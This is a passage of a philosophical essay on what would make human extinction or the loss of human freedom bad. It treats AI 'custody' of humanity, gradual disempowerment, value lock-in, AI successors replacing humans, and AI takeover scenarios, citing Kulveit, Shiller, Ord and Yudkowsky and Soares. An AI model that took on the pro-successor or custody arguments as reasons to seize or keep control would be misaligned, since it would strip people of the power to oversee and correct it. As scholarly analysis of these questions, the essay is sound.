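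Jonas wrote that the new duty was to ensure the existence of "mere candidates for a moral order". Candidates need only the capacity to make responsible decisions, which people may have without ever getting the chance to use it, just as a pianist may know how to play but never get to touch a piano. A humanity that kept this capacity but could never use it would therefore seem to be enough to fulfil the duty.

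Jonas wanted more than this. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that people must never gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". In the 1972 essay, he worried that schools might drug children to make them want to learn and that doctors might use electricity to pacify aggressive people. He thought each shortcut would turn people a little further from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". If making society easier to manage reduced people's autonomy, they would eventually have to ask whether the human enterprise was still worthwhile.

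But Jonas's argument from responsibility supports only some of these worries. If a drug left people unable to question their impulses, they could no longer take responsibility for anything, and he could object for the same reason that he objects to extinction. If instead a ruler made every public decision but let people raise their children and look after their sick parents, people would still have plenty of responsibility, so the argument would give him no reason to object.

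Jonas also held that people are responsible only for what is within their power. If people had no influence over humanity's future, they would have no responsibility for it to neglect. He could say that people ought to have as much responsibility as possible, but that would imply they ought to seek as much power as possible. That would be an odd conclusion for a philosopher who thought people's power already exceeded their wisdom and called for humility.

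To object to the custody case, Jonas would also have to assume that people should be able to *use* their capacity to decide important things. That assumption does require valuing freedom.

### Korsgaard on reason and humanity

Korsgaard, who follows Kant, connects people's ability to govern themselves to the survival of humanity in a different way. When an antelope sees a lion, it runs. A person who sees a lion may realise that she is afraid and ask whether her fear is a good reason to run. She may decide that it isn't if a child is in danger. Korsgaard thinks the person's response is up to her in a way that the antelope's is not.

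People therefore judge themselves by their actions and need to think well of themselves. One way they do this is by contributing to the continuing life of humanity. A doctor may see herself as part of a struggle against disease that began before she was born and will continue after she dies. For Korsgaard, extinction would be nearly catastrophic for human beings because it would remove an important source of value from their lives.

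Like Scheffler's doomsday scenario, this argument gives living people a reason to want successors, but a last generation might find enough meaning in looking after each other. The argument also treats self-government only as the source of a need. Someone can agree that people have this need, and that frustrating it would be bad, without valuing freedom for its own sake.

Korsgaard also connects humanity with freedom through Kant's theory of rights. For Kant, people are free if they can pursue their own ends without being subject to anyone else's will, an idea close to non-domination. A farmer who claims a right to his field demands that his neighbours keep off it. But he can't fairly demand this unless they have a guarantee that he will respect their rights too, and only a state can provide one. The neighbours have neighbours of their own, and so on around the world. Korsgaard concludes that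 anyone who claims a right is committed to some kind of world government or federation, and to seeing humanity as a "we" trying to achieve justice for everyone.

This argument relies on valuing freedom, but it doesn't give people a reason to make humanity last. If the last ten thousand people lived under a just constitution, the project would be complete. Nobody would be subject to a master, and the absence of a next generation would violate nobody's rights. The project would remain unfinished only if humanity died out before achieving justice.

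Neither argument implies that the world is better because it contains rational beings, so neither shows that rational activity ought to continue for its own sake. Korsgaard rejects the common view that human lives are better than animals' lives because humans have higher capacities. She thinks that what is good for a creature depends on its capacities, so a horse isn't missing anything by not enjoying opera.

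### Clifton's objection

In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton (2025) examines the view that postponing extinction matters if it ensures that rational activity continues. This view appeals to some people who reject utilitarianism because they agree with Narveson that we should make people happy but needn't create happy people. Clifton replies that we likewise have reason to make people rational, but not to create rational people.

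If a girl has a fever that makes her delirious, her parents have a reason to treat it so that she can think clearly again. But the fact that a child would think clearly doesn't seem to give a childless couple a reason to have one. If the value of rational activity gives people no reason to create rational beings, it gives them no reason to ensure that humanity has another generation.

Clifton thinks that this objection, like the one about utopia and dystopia, is "more robust" than its utilitarian counterpart. This may be because a happy child enjoys her life, so one can argue, as Beard and Kaczmarek do, that she benefits from being created. It is harder to see how being rational benefits a child unless it makes her life go better. A utilitarian can also at least say that a dystopia full of misery is worse than nothing.

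A defender of rational activity could reply, as Frick does about humanity, that people should want *some* rational beings always to exist but needn't want as many as possible. On this view, the childless couple has no special reason to have a child, but humanity as a whole has a reason to continue.

This reply makes Clifton's objection less decisive but also makes the view more like Frick's. When people want to preserve a game or a language, they usually care about a particular tradition with its own history. Rational activity in general isn't a tradition, and it could stop on Earth and begin again in another galaxy. If people want to preserve the human tradition of reasoning in particular, their case seems to rest mostly on the value of humanity.

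Clifton recommends that critics of utilitarianism investigate another alternative. Whatever they choose, they will need to explain why there should be future people without implying that every childless couple is doing something wrong.

### Making people free or making free people

Valuing freedom seems to give us a reason to free people who already exist, rather than to create more free people. An abolitionist who frees ten slaves has done something admirable for freedom. A couple who have ten free children may be good parents, but we wouldn't usually say that they had advanced the cause of freedom. And a slave owner couldn't make up for enslaving one person by having two free children.

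These examples show that the reason to free existing people differs from any reason to create free people, but they don't show that there is no reason to create free people. It may help to consider how someone who values freedom would rank different populations. Suppose seven billion people are free and another billion have masters.

| Outcome | Free people | People with masters | Share who are free |
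|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 billion | 1 billion | 87.5% |
| Liberation | 8 billion | 0 | 100% |
| Population doubles | 14 billion | 2 billion | 87.5% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

If the aim is to minimize the number of people with masters, extinction is as good as liberation. If it is to maximize the number of free people, doubling the population is better than liberating everyone, even though it gives another billion people masters. Neither seems to be what abolitionists wanted.

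Measuring freedom by the share of people who are free gives more sensible results. Liberation is best, and doubling the population is no improvement. But after extinction the share is undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. If what matters is that whoever exists should be free, we can't use freedom to say whether extinction would be better or worse.

Pettit could reject the claim that extinction is as good as liberation, because he thinks of non-domination as a status that people have among other people, and an empty world has no people. But this doesn't show that the absence of free people is a loss.

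Someone who believes that human extinction would be a loss could say that there should always be some human beings who direct their own lives, and that everyone who exists should be among them. This view doesn't require preferring doubling the population to liberating people. It also implies that extinction is bad in one respect, regardless of how many people would otherwise have existed.

### When extinction is freely chosen

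If everyone chose not to have children, humanity would die out, but the last generation would be free until the end. This case is the clearest test of whether freedom is a reason to preserve humanity. If freedom matters only for people who exist, the extinction would not be bad on grounds of freedom. Forcing people to have children would seriously violate their autonomy, and they would be right to resist.

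If free human life ought to continue, something valuable is lost when people decide to stop having children, even if they decide freely. It doesn't follow that anyone may force them to change their minds. A person who loves free speech can regret a newspaper's decision to close, and try to persuade the editor to keep going, without wanting the government to force her to publish. Similarly, others could make the case for having children and offer to help with childcare, but they would have to accept a refusal.

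Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up his freedom. Extinction, unlike slavery, leaves nobody living without freedom. Mill's argument therefore supports an objection to humanity freely choosing to die out only if it is bad for freedom to end, which is the point in dispute.

The decision may also be less free than it looks. Suppose every couple wants humanity to continue but would prefer that other people raise the children. Each couple chooses not to have any, and humanity dies out although nobody wanted it to. The couples had personal autonomy but lacked collective self-determination, because they never decided together what should happen to humanity. Someone who values collective self-determination can object to this kind of extinction, and would want people to discuss the problem and perhaps share the burden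 of raising children.

This objection would disappear if everyone discussed the matter and voted unanimously to have no children. Kaczmarek and Beard would still object, but their objection is about what people owe to earlier generations who made sacrifices, and the living would have governed themselves throughout. Jonas would object too, because the voters would be letting responsibility disappear from the world.

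Jonas imagined that medicine might abolish death, in which case people would also have to stop having children. If these ageless people were free, human freedom would continue without a next generation, so someone who wanted only for it to continue would have no objection. Jonas thought something would still be missing, because nobody would ever again see the world for the first time.

### Is freedom needed to oppose extinction?

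The most plausible argument from freedom is fairly short.

1. It is good for its own sake that there are human beings who direct their own lives.
2. Human extinction would mean that there were none.
3. So human extinction would be bad in at least one way.

This argument doesn't require valuing diversity or the survival of humans who aren't free. If the first premise is true, freedom is enough to show that extinction would be a loss, even in the childlessness case. But valuing freedom isn't enough by itself, because someone who thinks only that people should be free for as long as they exist will reject that premise.

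People who care nothing for freedom can still oppose human extinction because of the early deaths it might involve, the good lives it would prevent, or the value of humanity itself.

Like making humanity's value conditional on freedom, relying on freedom alone also gives no reason to keep humanity alive once people have lost their freedom forever. If their rulers then decided to kill them all painlessly, a defender of freedom could object that nobody had asked the victims, but she would also need to be able to say that their lives were worth living.

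## AI catastrophes that people survive

Someone who opposes extinction only for the sake of freedom struggles to explain why humanity should go on living if it had lost its freedom forever. Others may value only humanity's survival, either for its own sake or for the good lives people will have. If AI systems took permanent control and looked after everyone well, they would get what they want, so it is unclear what they could object to.

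### Why existential risk includes more than extinction

Researchers who study the worst risks to humanity use the term *existential catastrophe* for more than extinction. Bostrom's 2002 account, as Sienicki and Sienicki summarise it, includes the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. Humanity could lose its potential without anyone dying, just as a talented girl whose parents never let her leave the house would survive but miss most of what she could have done.

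In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". People might die out, survive with no prospect of rebuilding civilisation, or end up in an *unrecoverable dystopia*, where civilisation continues in a terrible form "with little or no value".

Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia. In an *enforced* dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want it and impose it on the rest. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants it. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society whose rules require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks a rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. In a *desired* dystopia, most of the inhabitants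 approve of a world that has lost its value. Bostrom's example is an advanced society of digital minds that insist they are conscious but aren't, so there is nobody whose life can go well.

The custody case, in which people live comfortably under AI systems that nobody can displace, could be an enforced or a desired dystopia, depending on how people felt about it. But it may not be a dystopia, because comfortable lives in many cultures seem to have considerable value. The EA Forum entry notes that what counts as a dystopia varies with the moral theory. A classical utilitarian might use the word even for a world where everyone lived forever as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, if a vastly happier world had been possible.

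This gives someone who cares only about welfare one way to object to custody. Suppose humanity could have achieved a future worth 1,000 units of welfare, and custody produces 200. Extinction would lose 1,000 units and custody would lose 800, so she can say that custody is almost as bad as extinction. But she objects only to the lost welfare, not to AI systems being in charge. She would have to say the same if free people chose a quiet life worth 200, and she would have no complaint if the AI systems produced the full 1,000.

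Her verdict also depends on how she measures the loss. Greaves considers whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free humanity has a 10% chance of reaching 1,000 units of value and a 90% chance of destroying itself and getting nothing, so its expected value is 100. If AI rulers guarantee 200, this is a catastrophe by the first definition, because humanity's potential falls from 1,000 to 200, but an improvement by the second, because its expected value doubles.

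Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether human beings survive, whether they keep enough capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation, and whether they keep meaningful influence over its direction. They don't try to measure outcomes on a single scale. People can have this influence without supervising every machine, as long as they have institutions that let them challenge decisions and change the arrangements. The table applies these questions to three of our test cases and to a collapse from which people never recover.

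| Outcome | Do people survive? | Can they sustain or rebuild civilisation? | Do they influence its direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | No | No | No |
| Permanent collapse | Yes | No | Little, if any |
| Custody | Yes | Yes, with AI systems in charge | No |
| Uniformity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Custody is an existential catastrophe on this classification if the loss of influence is great enough to curtail humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that deciding whether it is great enough is partly a moral judgement. Uniformity isn't an existential catastrophe on this classification, because people who freely share a single outlook still govern themselves. Anyone who thinks uniformity would be a catastrophe must value something these three questions leave out.

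Including custody can also substantially raise estimates of risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI devastates civilisation, and a 30% chance that such a disaster leads to extinction or another permanent loss. That gives a 3% risk. If there is also a 4% chance that people lose power forever without any disaster, the total is 7%, and someone who looked only at disasters would miss more than half of it.

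### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) introduced the concept of *gradual disempowerment*, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes from older scenarios in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because they can't function without people's participation.

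A bakery needs workers and customers, so it has to offer wages that people will accept and make bread that they like. If AI systems did the baking, and most spending in the economy was between AI-run companies, businesses would have less reason to employ people or make things for them.

States depend on people in a similar way. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue by taxing wages. If half the workforce goes on strike, it loses up to 30% of its income and will probably negotiate. If AI companies pay nearly all the tax and wages supply only 2%, the same strike costs it 1%. A ruler also has to worry that human soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but armed drones would not refuse.

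Control over culture may be harder to take from people, since they choose which songs to sing and which stories to tell their children. But if AI systems wrote most of what people read and kept them company for much of the day, ideas could spread because they served the systems' goals, whether or not they helped people.

Kulveit and colleagues add that existing incentives sometimes work against people, and that AI systems may follow those incentives more aggressively. A news site that profits from making readers angry could use AI to make them much angrier. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for political campaigns and advertising, and people who have come to distrust human judgement may be happy to hand the courts over to AI.

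No single step has to be violent or even unpopular. A company cuts costs, a ministry gets better forecasts and a patient chooses the more accurate doctor. Nobody decides that humanity should lose its power, so there may be no obvious moment to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count this as an existential catastrophe.

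People might not stay comfortable in the meantime. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could displace people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. One of its recommendations is to make sure that people's needs are still met. Someone who values only survival can support that without hesitation. But even if governments met those needs, people might still be powerless.

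*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in a similar account, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a serious gap in both accounts, because workers who are losing their jobs can strike or vote for limits on AI, and they have the most power to do so early on, when the economy still needs them.

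Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests a reply. If economic power shapes politics and culture, the companies that profit from AI can weaken support for limits on it, and people may not see the danger until strikes have stopped working. Competition between countries could also weaken that support, because each country might fear falling behind if it slowed down alone. Resistance could therefore plausibly fail, though this doesn't show that it would. That possibility is enough here, because we are asking what would be bad about people losing power in this way.

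### Is a powerless humanity safe?

Someone who values only survival can still object to the custody case because it's dangerous. People would depend on the goodwill of the AI systems ruling them. If the systems' goals changed, or the systems found another use for the world's farmland, nobody could stop them.

Even a small risk of extinction in each century becomes a large risk over many centuries. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each century that the AI systems stop protecting people and humanity dies out. Humanity would then have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving for 100 centuries, and about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000.

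Well-meaning rulers could also make mistakes. If they misjudged a new crop disease, people whose ancestors gave up farming generations ago might not know how to feed themselves. Someone who values only survival therefore has a reason to want people to keep important skills and some way of taking back control.

But people who govern themselves can make fatal mistakes too. If a self-governing humanity had a 2% chance per century of destroying itself, custody would be safer, and someone who cared only about safety would have to accept the loss of freedom. Her objection to custody therefore depends on which arrangement is riskier.

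Now suppose that the AI systems are kind, always protect people, make no serious mistakes, and are better than people at preventing wars and pandemics. Her objection would then no longer apply. Giving people back their power would only add to the risk, so she would have a reason to oppose anyone who tried to regain it.

Someone who values non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that could interfere at will, can still object, because the AI systems could close every school or split up every family tomorrow. They won't, but people live as they like only because their rulers let them, just as Inês keeps her house only because her landowner is fond of her.

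It may matter why the AI systems are kind. If their designers made them unable to act against people's interests, they can't interfere at will, and their design might protect people as a tenancy law would protect Inês. If so, the objection from domination would no longer apply either.

The law differs from the design in two ways, however. First, Inês can take her landowner to court, and she and her fellow citizens can vote to change the law, whereas people in the custody case can neither enforce nor amend the rule that protects them. Second, the AI systems would still decide what people's interests were. If they concluded that children did better when strangers raised them, the rule would not stop them from acting on that conclusion. A defender of freedom could also appeal to collective self-determination, since even perfectly constrained rulers would make decisions that people should make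 together.

Ord's definition complicates this because, as *Are existential risks just about humanity?* notes, he wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we create. If the AI rulers were moral agents, humanity in Ord's sense would still be running the world, and custody might not curtail its potential. This wouldn't satisfy someone who values freedom, since a colonised people isn't self-governing just because its colonisers are human.

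### Could custody be good enough?

Many people would find it odd to call custody a catastrophe if everyone were safe and happy, and it has several points in its favor.

Most people already have very little influence over humanity's future. A farmer in a country with 100 million voters may never change the result of an election. She cares mostly about her family, her friends and her land, and she might hardly notice if AI systems quietly replaced the government. If her life gets no worse, it is hard to see how she has suffered a disaster.

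But a small share of power is different from none. The farmer has little influence because she shares it with millions of equals, and together they can remove a government that treats them badly. Under custody, they could not remove their rulers even if they all agreed. Someone might still value political power only as protection against bad treatment, in which case reliably kind rulers would make it unnecessary.

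We also accept being in the care of others when they know better. Parents make decisions for a small child, and nobody considers the child a victim. The gap in understanding between AI systems and us might be at least as large as the gap between a parent and a toddler. But caring parents usually want their daughter to grow up and make her own decisions. If she remained a happy toddler for eighty years, most of us would think something had gone badly wrong, even if she never felt frustrated. People in the custody case are already adults, so their loss would be of a different kind, but it would also last for as long as they lived.

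Finally, people might approve of their rulers. Suppose the AI systems hold a vote every ten years, and 95% of people choose to leave them in charge. The result would be weak evidence of real approval if the systems had also written the schoolbooks. If instead people had heard the best arguments on both sides and still approved, they would be living by values they endorsed, and it would be hard to say that they lacked personal autonomy. But they still wouldn't be free to replace their rulers, because nobody can displace the AI systems, even by voting against them.

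These replies show that people lose something under custody if freedom is valuable for its own sake, but not that custody is as bad as extinction. Nearly everyone in custody would be glad to be alive, and most defenders of freedom would rather be looked after than killed. To treat the two as equally bad, we would have to give freedom enormous weight or hold that humanity's existence has value only while people are free. Someone can reject both views and still think custody is one of the worst things that could happen to humanity, because it would last forever and affect everyone.

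### Value lock-in

Sagan assumed that humanity could last 10 million years. If so, custody that lasted a century before people regained control would take up one part in 100,000 of the future, whereas permanent custody would affect all of it.

Permanence also prevents people from correcting moral mistakes. *Value lock-in* happens when one set of values comes to direct the future and nobody can later change those values. This has been difficult to achieve because rulers die and their successors have their own ideas. AI systems might avoid this problem if they could copy themselves exactly and keep their goals unchanged.

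If the rulers of a slave-owning empire in 1700 had been able to hand power to machines that faithfully applied their values, there might still be slaves there today. We probably have moral blind spots too, perhaps about animals or prisons, and machines that faithfully applied our values could make them permanent. A government run by humans could also do this if it used AI to stop anyone from ever challenging its principles.

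Someone who cares only about welfare can object to AI systems locking in a set of values, because mistaken values may make people miserable for millions of years. But if the systems had somehow worked out exactly how to make lives go well, she would want those values locked in, since later generations could only change them for the worse. A defender of freedom would still object that people should be able to choose their own values, including worse ones.

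Defenders of freedom can accept some kinds of lock-in. Many would gladly make slavery impossible forever, which would rule out one way of treating people but leave most other choices open. Custody by an AI, however, would settle who made every important decision.

In the uniformity case, nobody has locked anything. Someone worried about permanent mistakes may still think uniformity is nearly as dangerous as locking, because an error can last as long when nobody questions it as when questioning it is forbidden. But if people's shared values were sound, this worry would be no reason to object to uniformity either.

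Outside a thought experiment, it would be very hard to know that a loss of power was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimate of the chances proves that recovery is impossible. Showing that it is impossible requires explaining why every realistic way to recover will remain unavailable. People who had lived under AI control for 300 years might still regain their independence in the next century, so those who valued it would have a reason to keep looking for a way.

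### Two public statements

Public warnings about AI have also differed in which catastrophes they mention. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which many leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed in May 2023, begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and until the project had "strong public buy-in". A paragraph of context above the statement lists concerns about human disempowerment and "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", as well as risks to national security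 and "even potential human extinction".

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in the statement itself | Extinction | None |
| Outcomes in the introduction | No specific outcome | Disempowerment, loss of freedom and control, extinction and others |
| What signatories ask for | That the world treat the risk as a priority | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| When it would end | No end specified | After scientific consensus and public support |

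A person who signs the 2023 statement must think that AI might cause extinction and that preventing this is important, but she needn't accept any particular explanation of why extinction would be bad. An equivalence theorist who cares about the deaths could sign it alongside a utilitarian who cares about future happiness. Signers also needn't think that custody would be acceptable, since people can warn about one danger without denying others. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned disempowerment among the "immediate AI risks", separately from the threat to human existence.

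The 2025 statement commits its signatories to a much more specific policy, but again doesn't commit them to a reason for it. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed both statements. Russell describes the proposal as requiring adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction, and doesn't mention freedom.

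Signatories who value only survival can still accept the word "controllably", even though it excludes the custody case, in which people could not control the rulers. They can want control as a precaution, and public support because it makes reckless projects less likely. The same ambiguity affects a US poll that Hardin reports, in which 64% of people thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The result doesn't show how many would accept a superintelligence that was safe but uncontrollable.

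The conditions in the 2025 statement also apply only to *developing* superintelligence. Scientists could agree that a system was controllable, the public could welcome it, and people could then hand over one decision after another until they had no way to take them back. Someone who wanted to prevent that would have to ask for something neither statement includes, such as a lasting right to overrule AI systems and institutions strong enough to use it.

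## AI successors with free and varied lives

Freedom and diversity could give people reasons to welcome what AI might do, as well as reasons to object to it. If humanity died out gently and left behind conscious AIs that governed themselves and lived in more ways than people ever have, the world might contain more freedom and diversity than it does now. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that people should make way for successors of this kind, mainly because the successors would have better lives.

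### Shiller's argument

His argument has five premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally.
2. They will be able to give these minds much better lives than human beings have.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial beings could make better use of them.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
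5. Humanity could die out gradually at a comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
6. So people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller assumes the first premise without defending it. The AIs he imagines could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and have free will in whatever sense people have it. He supports the second premise by noting that evolution shaped people to survive, not to be happy. We age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly, and designers needn't copy any of this. If some hardship makes life better, they could include the right amount, which Shiller thinks human lives are unlikely to contain by luck. He also considers improving people instead of replacing them, but even perfect humans would need farmland, and he expects improving people to be harder than starting from scratch.

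Shiller bases the fourth premise on a more familiar idea, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Most people accept this about global warming. Yet climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born into a hotter world would not have existed under a different policy. If it is wrong to bring about a worse-off population instead of a better-off one, Shiller sees no good way to deny that we have reason to bring about the better-off one.

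This premise compares one possible population with another, so it doesn't imply that adding happy people makes the world better. Someone can accept the premise and still reject the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare. But she would then have no reason to create successors if otherwise nobody would exist.

Suppose that eight billion people have a welfare of 50 each, and that the same resources could support 80 billion AIs with a welfare of 90 each. Replacing the people with the AIs would raise total welfare from 400 billion to 7.2 trillion, and average welfare from 50 to 90. In the dystopia problem, a huge population could have high total welfare even though each life was drab. Here the individual lives are better too, so the usual reasons for distrusting the total view don't apply.

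Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves with artificial offspring would be the "good and decent thing" to do. He accepts that people may have a right to have children, and he does not want anyone to force the change on people or to commit suicide. Each generation could instead be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company.

The fifth premise is the easiest to doubt. Many people badly want human descendants, so giving them up would be a large sacrifice. Shiller thinks this attachment is understandable but may be a bias. But a man who loves an ugly house for bad reasons still loses something when he moves out. Shiller's own principle might not require people to give up humanity's continuation while most of them still care about it. In the replacement case, they may no longer care, so the premise could be true.

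### Diversity and a token humanity

None of Shiller's premises concerns diversity, but he considers the objection that gorillas, giant pandas and human beings all make the world more varied, even if none of them has the best possible life.

Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical artificial creatures covered the Earth. But people all have similar bodies and goals, and designers could give AIs many more forms. On Weitzman's measure, which depends on how different the kinds are, a few very unusual kinds of AI might more than make up for the loss of humanity. Shiller adds that people have done great damage to other species, and that AIs that needed less land could leave more of it wild. In a footnote, however, he finds it about equally plausible that artificial beings should replace *all* animal life, to end the suffering of wild animals. Anyone who values natural diversity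 will want much less replacement than that.

Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off in order to make the world more varied. This reply is weak because a woman with a good human life has not lost an artificial one, which would have belonged to someone else.

His last and more useful reply is that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities. If humans in our example kept 1% of the resources, enough for 80 million people, and AIs used the rest, total welfare would be about 7.13 trillion instead of 7.2 trillion, a loss of less than 1%. *Homo sapiens* would survive, and anyone who valued humanity even modestly for its own sake could think the loss worthwhile.

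Frick thinks we have reason to create only as many people as it takes to sustain humanity in good conditions, so 80 million might satisfy him. Finneron-Burns's *Last Man Standing* suggests that a handful would not be enough. But 80 million people living among 79 billion AIs more capable than they are would probably depend on the AIs' goodwill. People who object to the custody case would object to this dependence too, unless the humans had some reliable protection.

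### When replacement doesn't count as extinction

Replacing humans with AI successors may not count as extinction under the broad definitions that Bostrom, Ord, and Greaves and MacAskill use, because the successors could count as humanity.

Someone could therefore promise to prevent human extinction, help bring about a world without human beings, and claim to have kept the promise. Many people who relied on that promise would feel cheated. Similarly, if a charity raised money to save the tiger and then bred a happier striped animal to replace it, donors would probably object, even if the charity's constitution defined "tiger" broadly enough to include the new animal.

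### The movement for a "worthy successor"

Some people now campaign for AI to succeed humanity. One of the best known is Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts the podcast The Trajectory. The episode *Martin Rees* describes the podcast as being about "what's after man" and how people should define and create a worthy successor. Its title attributes to Rees, an astrophysicist, the view that if AIs are conscious, "we should step aside".

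Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium that Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

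His guests did not all want the same thing. Some hoped to merge with machines or upload their minds. One researcher from a major AI company told Vox he would accept the end of humanity because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Not every AI would qualify as a worthy successor. The topics listed for Wright's (2026) interview with Faggella, *AI After Us*, include scenarios to avoid and the traits a successor should have.

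Forethought outlines a related case for handing the future to reflective AIs, which would revise their values after careful philosophical thought. It argues that the world would probably miss out on almost all possible value if AI instead locked in something close to present human values. People could survive after handing over decisions, so this case could lead to AIs taking charge of the future without replacing humanity.

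Most arguments about AI and extinction are about what will happen, not whether extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular podcast, and found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether AI could escape human control, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. People who want AI to succeed humanity can agree with either man's forecast and still disagree that extinction would be bad.

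*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation for the idea's appeal. People who build AI may feel torn if they also think it is dangerous, and believing that they are on the right side of history would comfort them. This may well be true of some of them, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so we have to look at the arguments.

A better objection is that very few people would make the decision. A biologist at the New York event expected that only a select group would make it through a merger with AI. If a few laboratories created humanity's successors without asking anyone else, they would deprive the rest of humanity of collective self-determination. This objection rests on the freedom of people now alive, so it would no longer apply if everyone had a real say and agreed.

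Some advocates don't rule out killing. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked people to imagine that AIs take over and "kill us all", and to consider whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. People can answer that their own deaths would be bad, whatever came afterwards. That objection rests on the value of their lives or on their right to decide about them. Shiller's argument doesn't support Sutton here, since Shiller requires replacement to be gentle.

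### A tragedy or an astronomical loss?

Suppose AI killed everyone but then built a flourishing civilisation of its own. Someone who cares equally about all conscious beings can call the killing a terrible tragedy and still deny that it would be an *astronomical* loss. Eight billion people would die, but there would still be a far greater number of good lives in the future, lived by AIs.

This affects how much people should give up to reduce the risk. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the probability of such a killing by one percentage point, but that 200 million people whom new medicines could have saved would die during the delay. The table uses Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives.

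| What follows the killing | Lives lost, after subtracting good AI lives | Expected lives saved by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 500 trillion | About 5 trillion |
| AIs with equally many good lives | 8 billion | 80 million |
| An even chance of either | About 250 trillion | About 2.5 trillion |

The delay is clearly worthwhile in the first row, but in the second it loses more lives than it saves. Someone who supports the delay even then must give more weight to something other than the number of good lives, such as a special concern for humanity.

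If there is an even chance that the AIs' lives would be worthless, the delay again preserves far more value than it loses. But if there is an even chance that the AI civilisation would be worth either nothing or twice as much as ours, its expected value is the same as in the second row. So uncertainty about what AIs will be like doesn't settle the matter by itself. We need some reason to expect their lives to be better or worse than ours.

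### Would anything of value remain?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect the successors to be worth almost nothing. Yet in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They even think humanity should build superintelligence one day.

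They object to doing it soon, before people understand how. They expect the resulting AI to kill everyone, which they call a grotesque tragedy in its own right. They add that the AI might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They think most possible minds don't care about leaving room for others, so the first superintelligence might take all the resources within its reach and prevent any other civilisation from arising.

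Soares illustrates this with a parable about an AI that destroys all life and fills many galaxies with puppet shows. No two of the puppets' lines are alike, but nobody is there to watch. The effective number of types in that universe could be enormous, but hardly anyone would think this variety made up for the deaths. People who value diversity usually want many kinds of *good lives*, which is also what the argument from diversity requires.

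Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore oppose an AI takeover without giving humanity any special value. They appeal to the lives of people now alive, and to a happy and varied future for minds of any kind. Most of their case depends on a prediction about what a hastily built AI would do. That prediction is false in the replacement case, where nobody kills anyone and the successors have free and varied lives. Yudkowsky and Soares might still prefer humans and AIs to live side by side, and they deny that people must choose between a future for humans only and one without humans.

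Other critics doubt that AIs would be conscious at all. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, but they suggest preparing a successor in case something like an incurable virus brings humanity close to extinction. Someone who values humanity for its own sake can accept this plan and still oppose causing human extinction to make way for a better successor.

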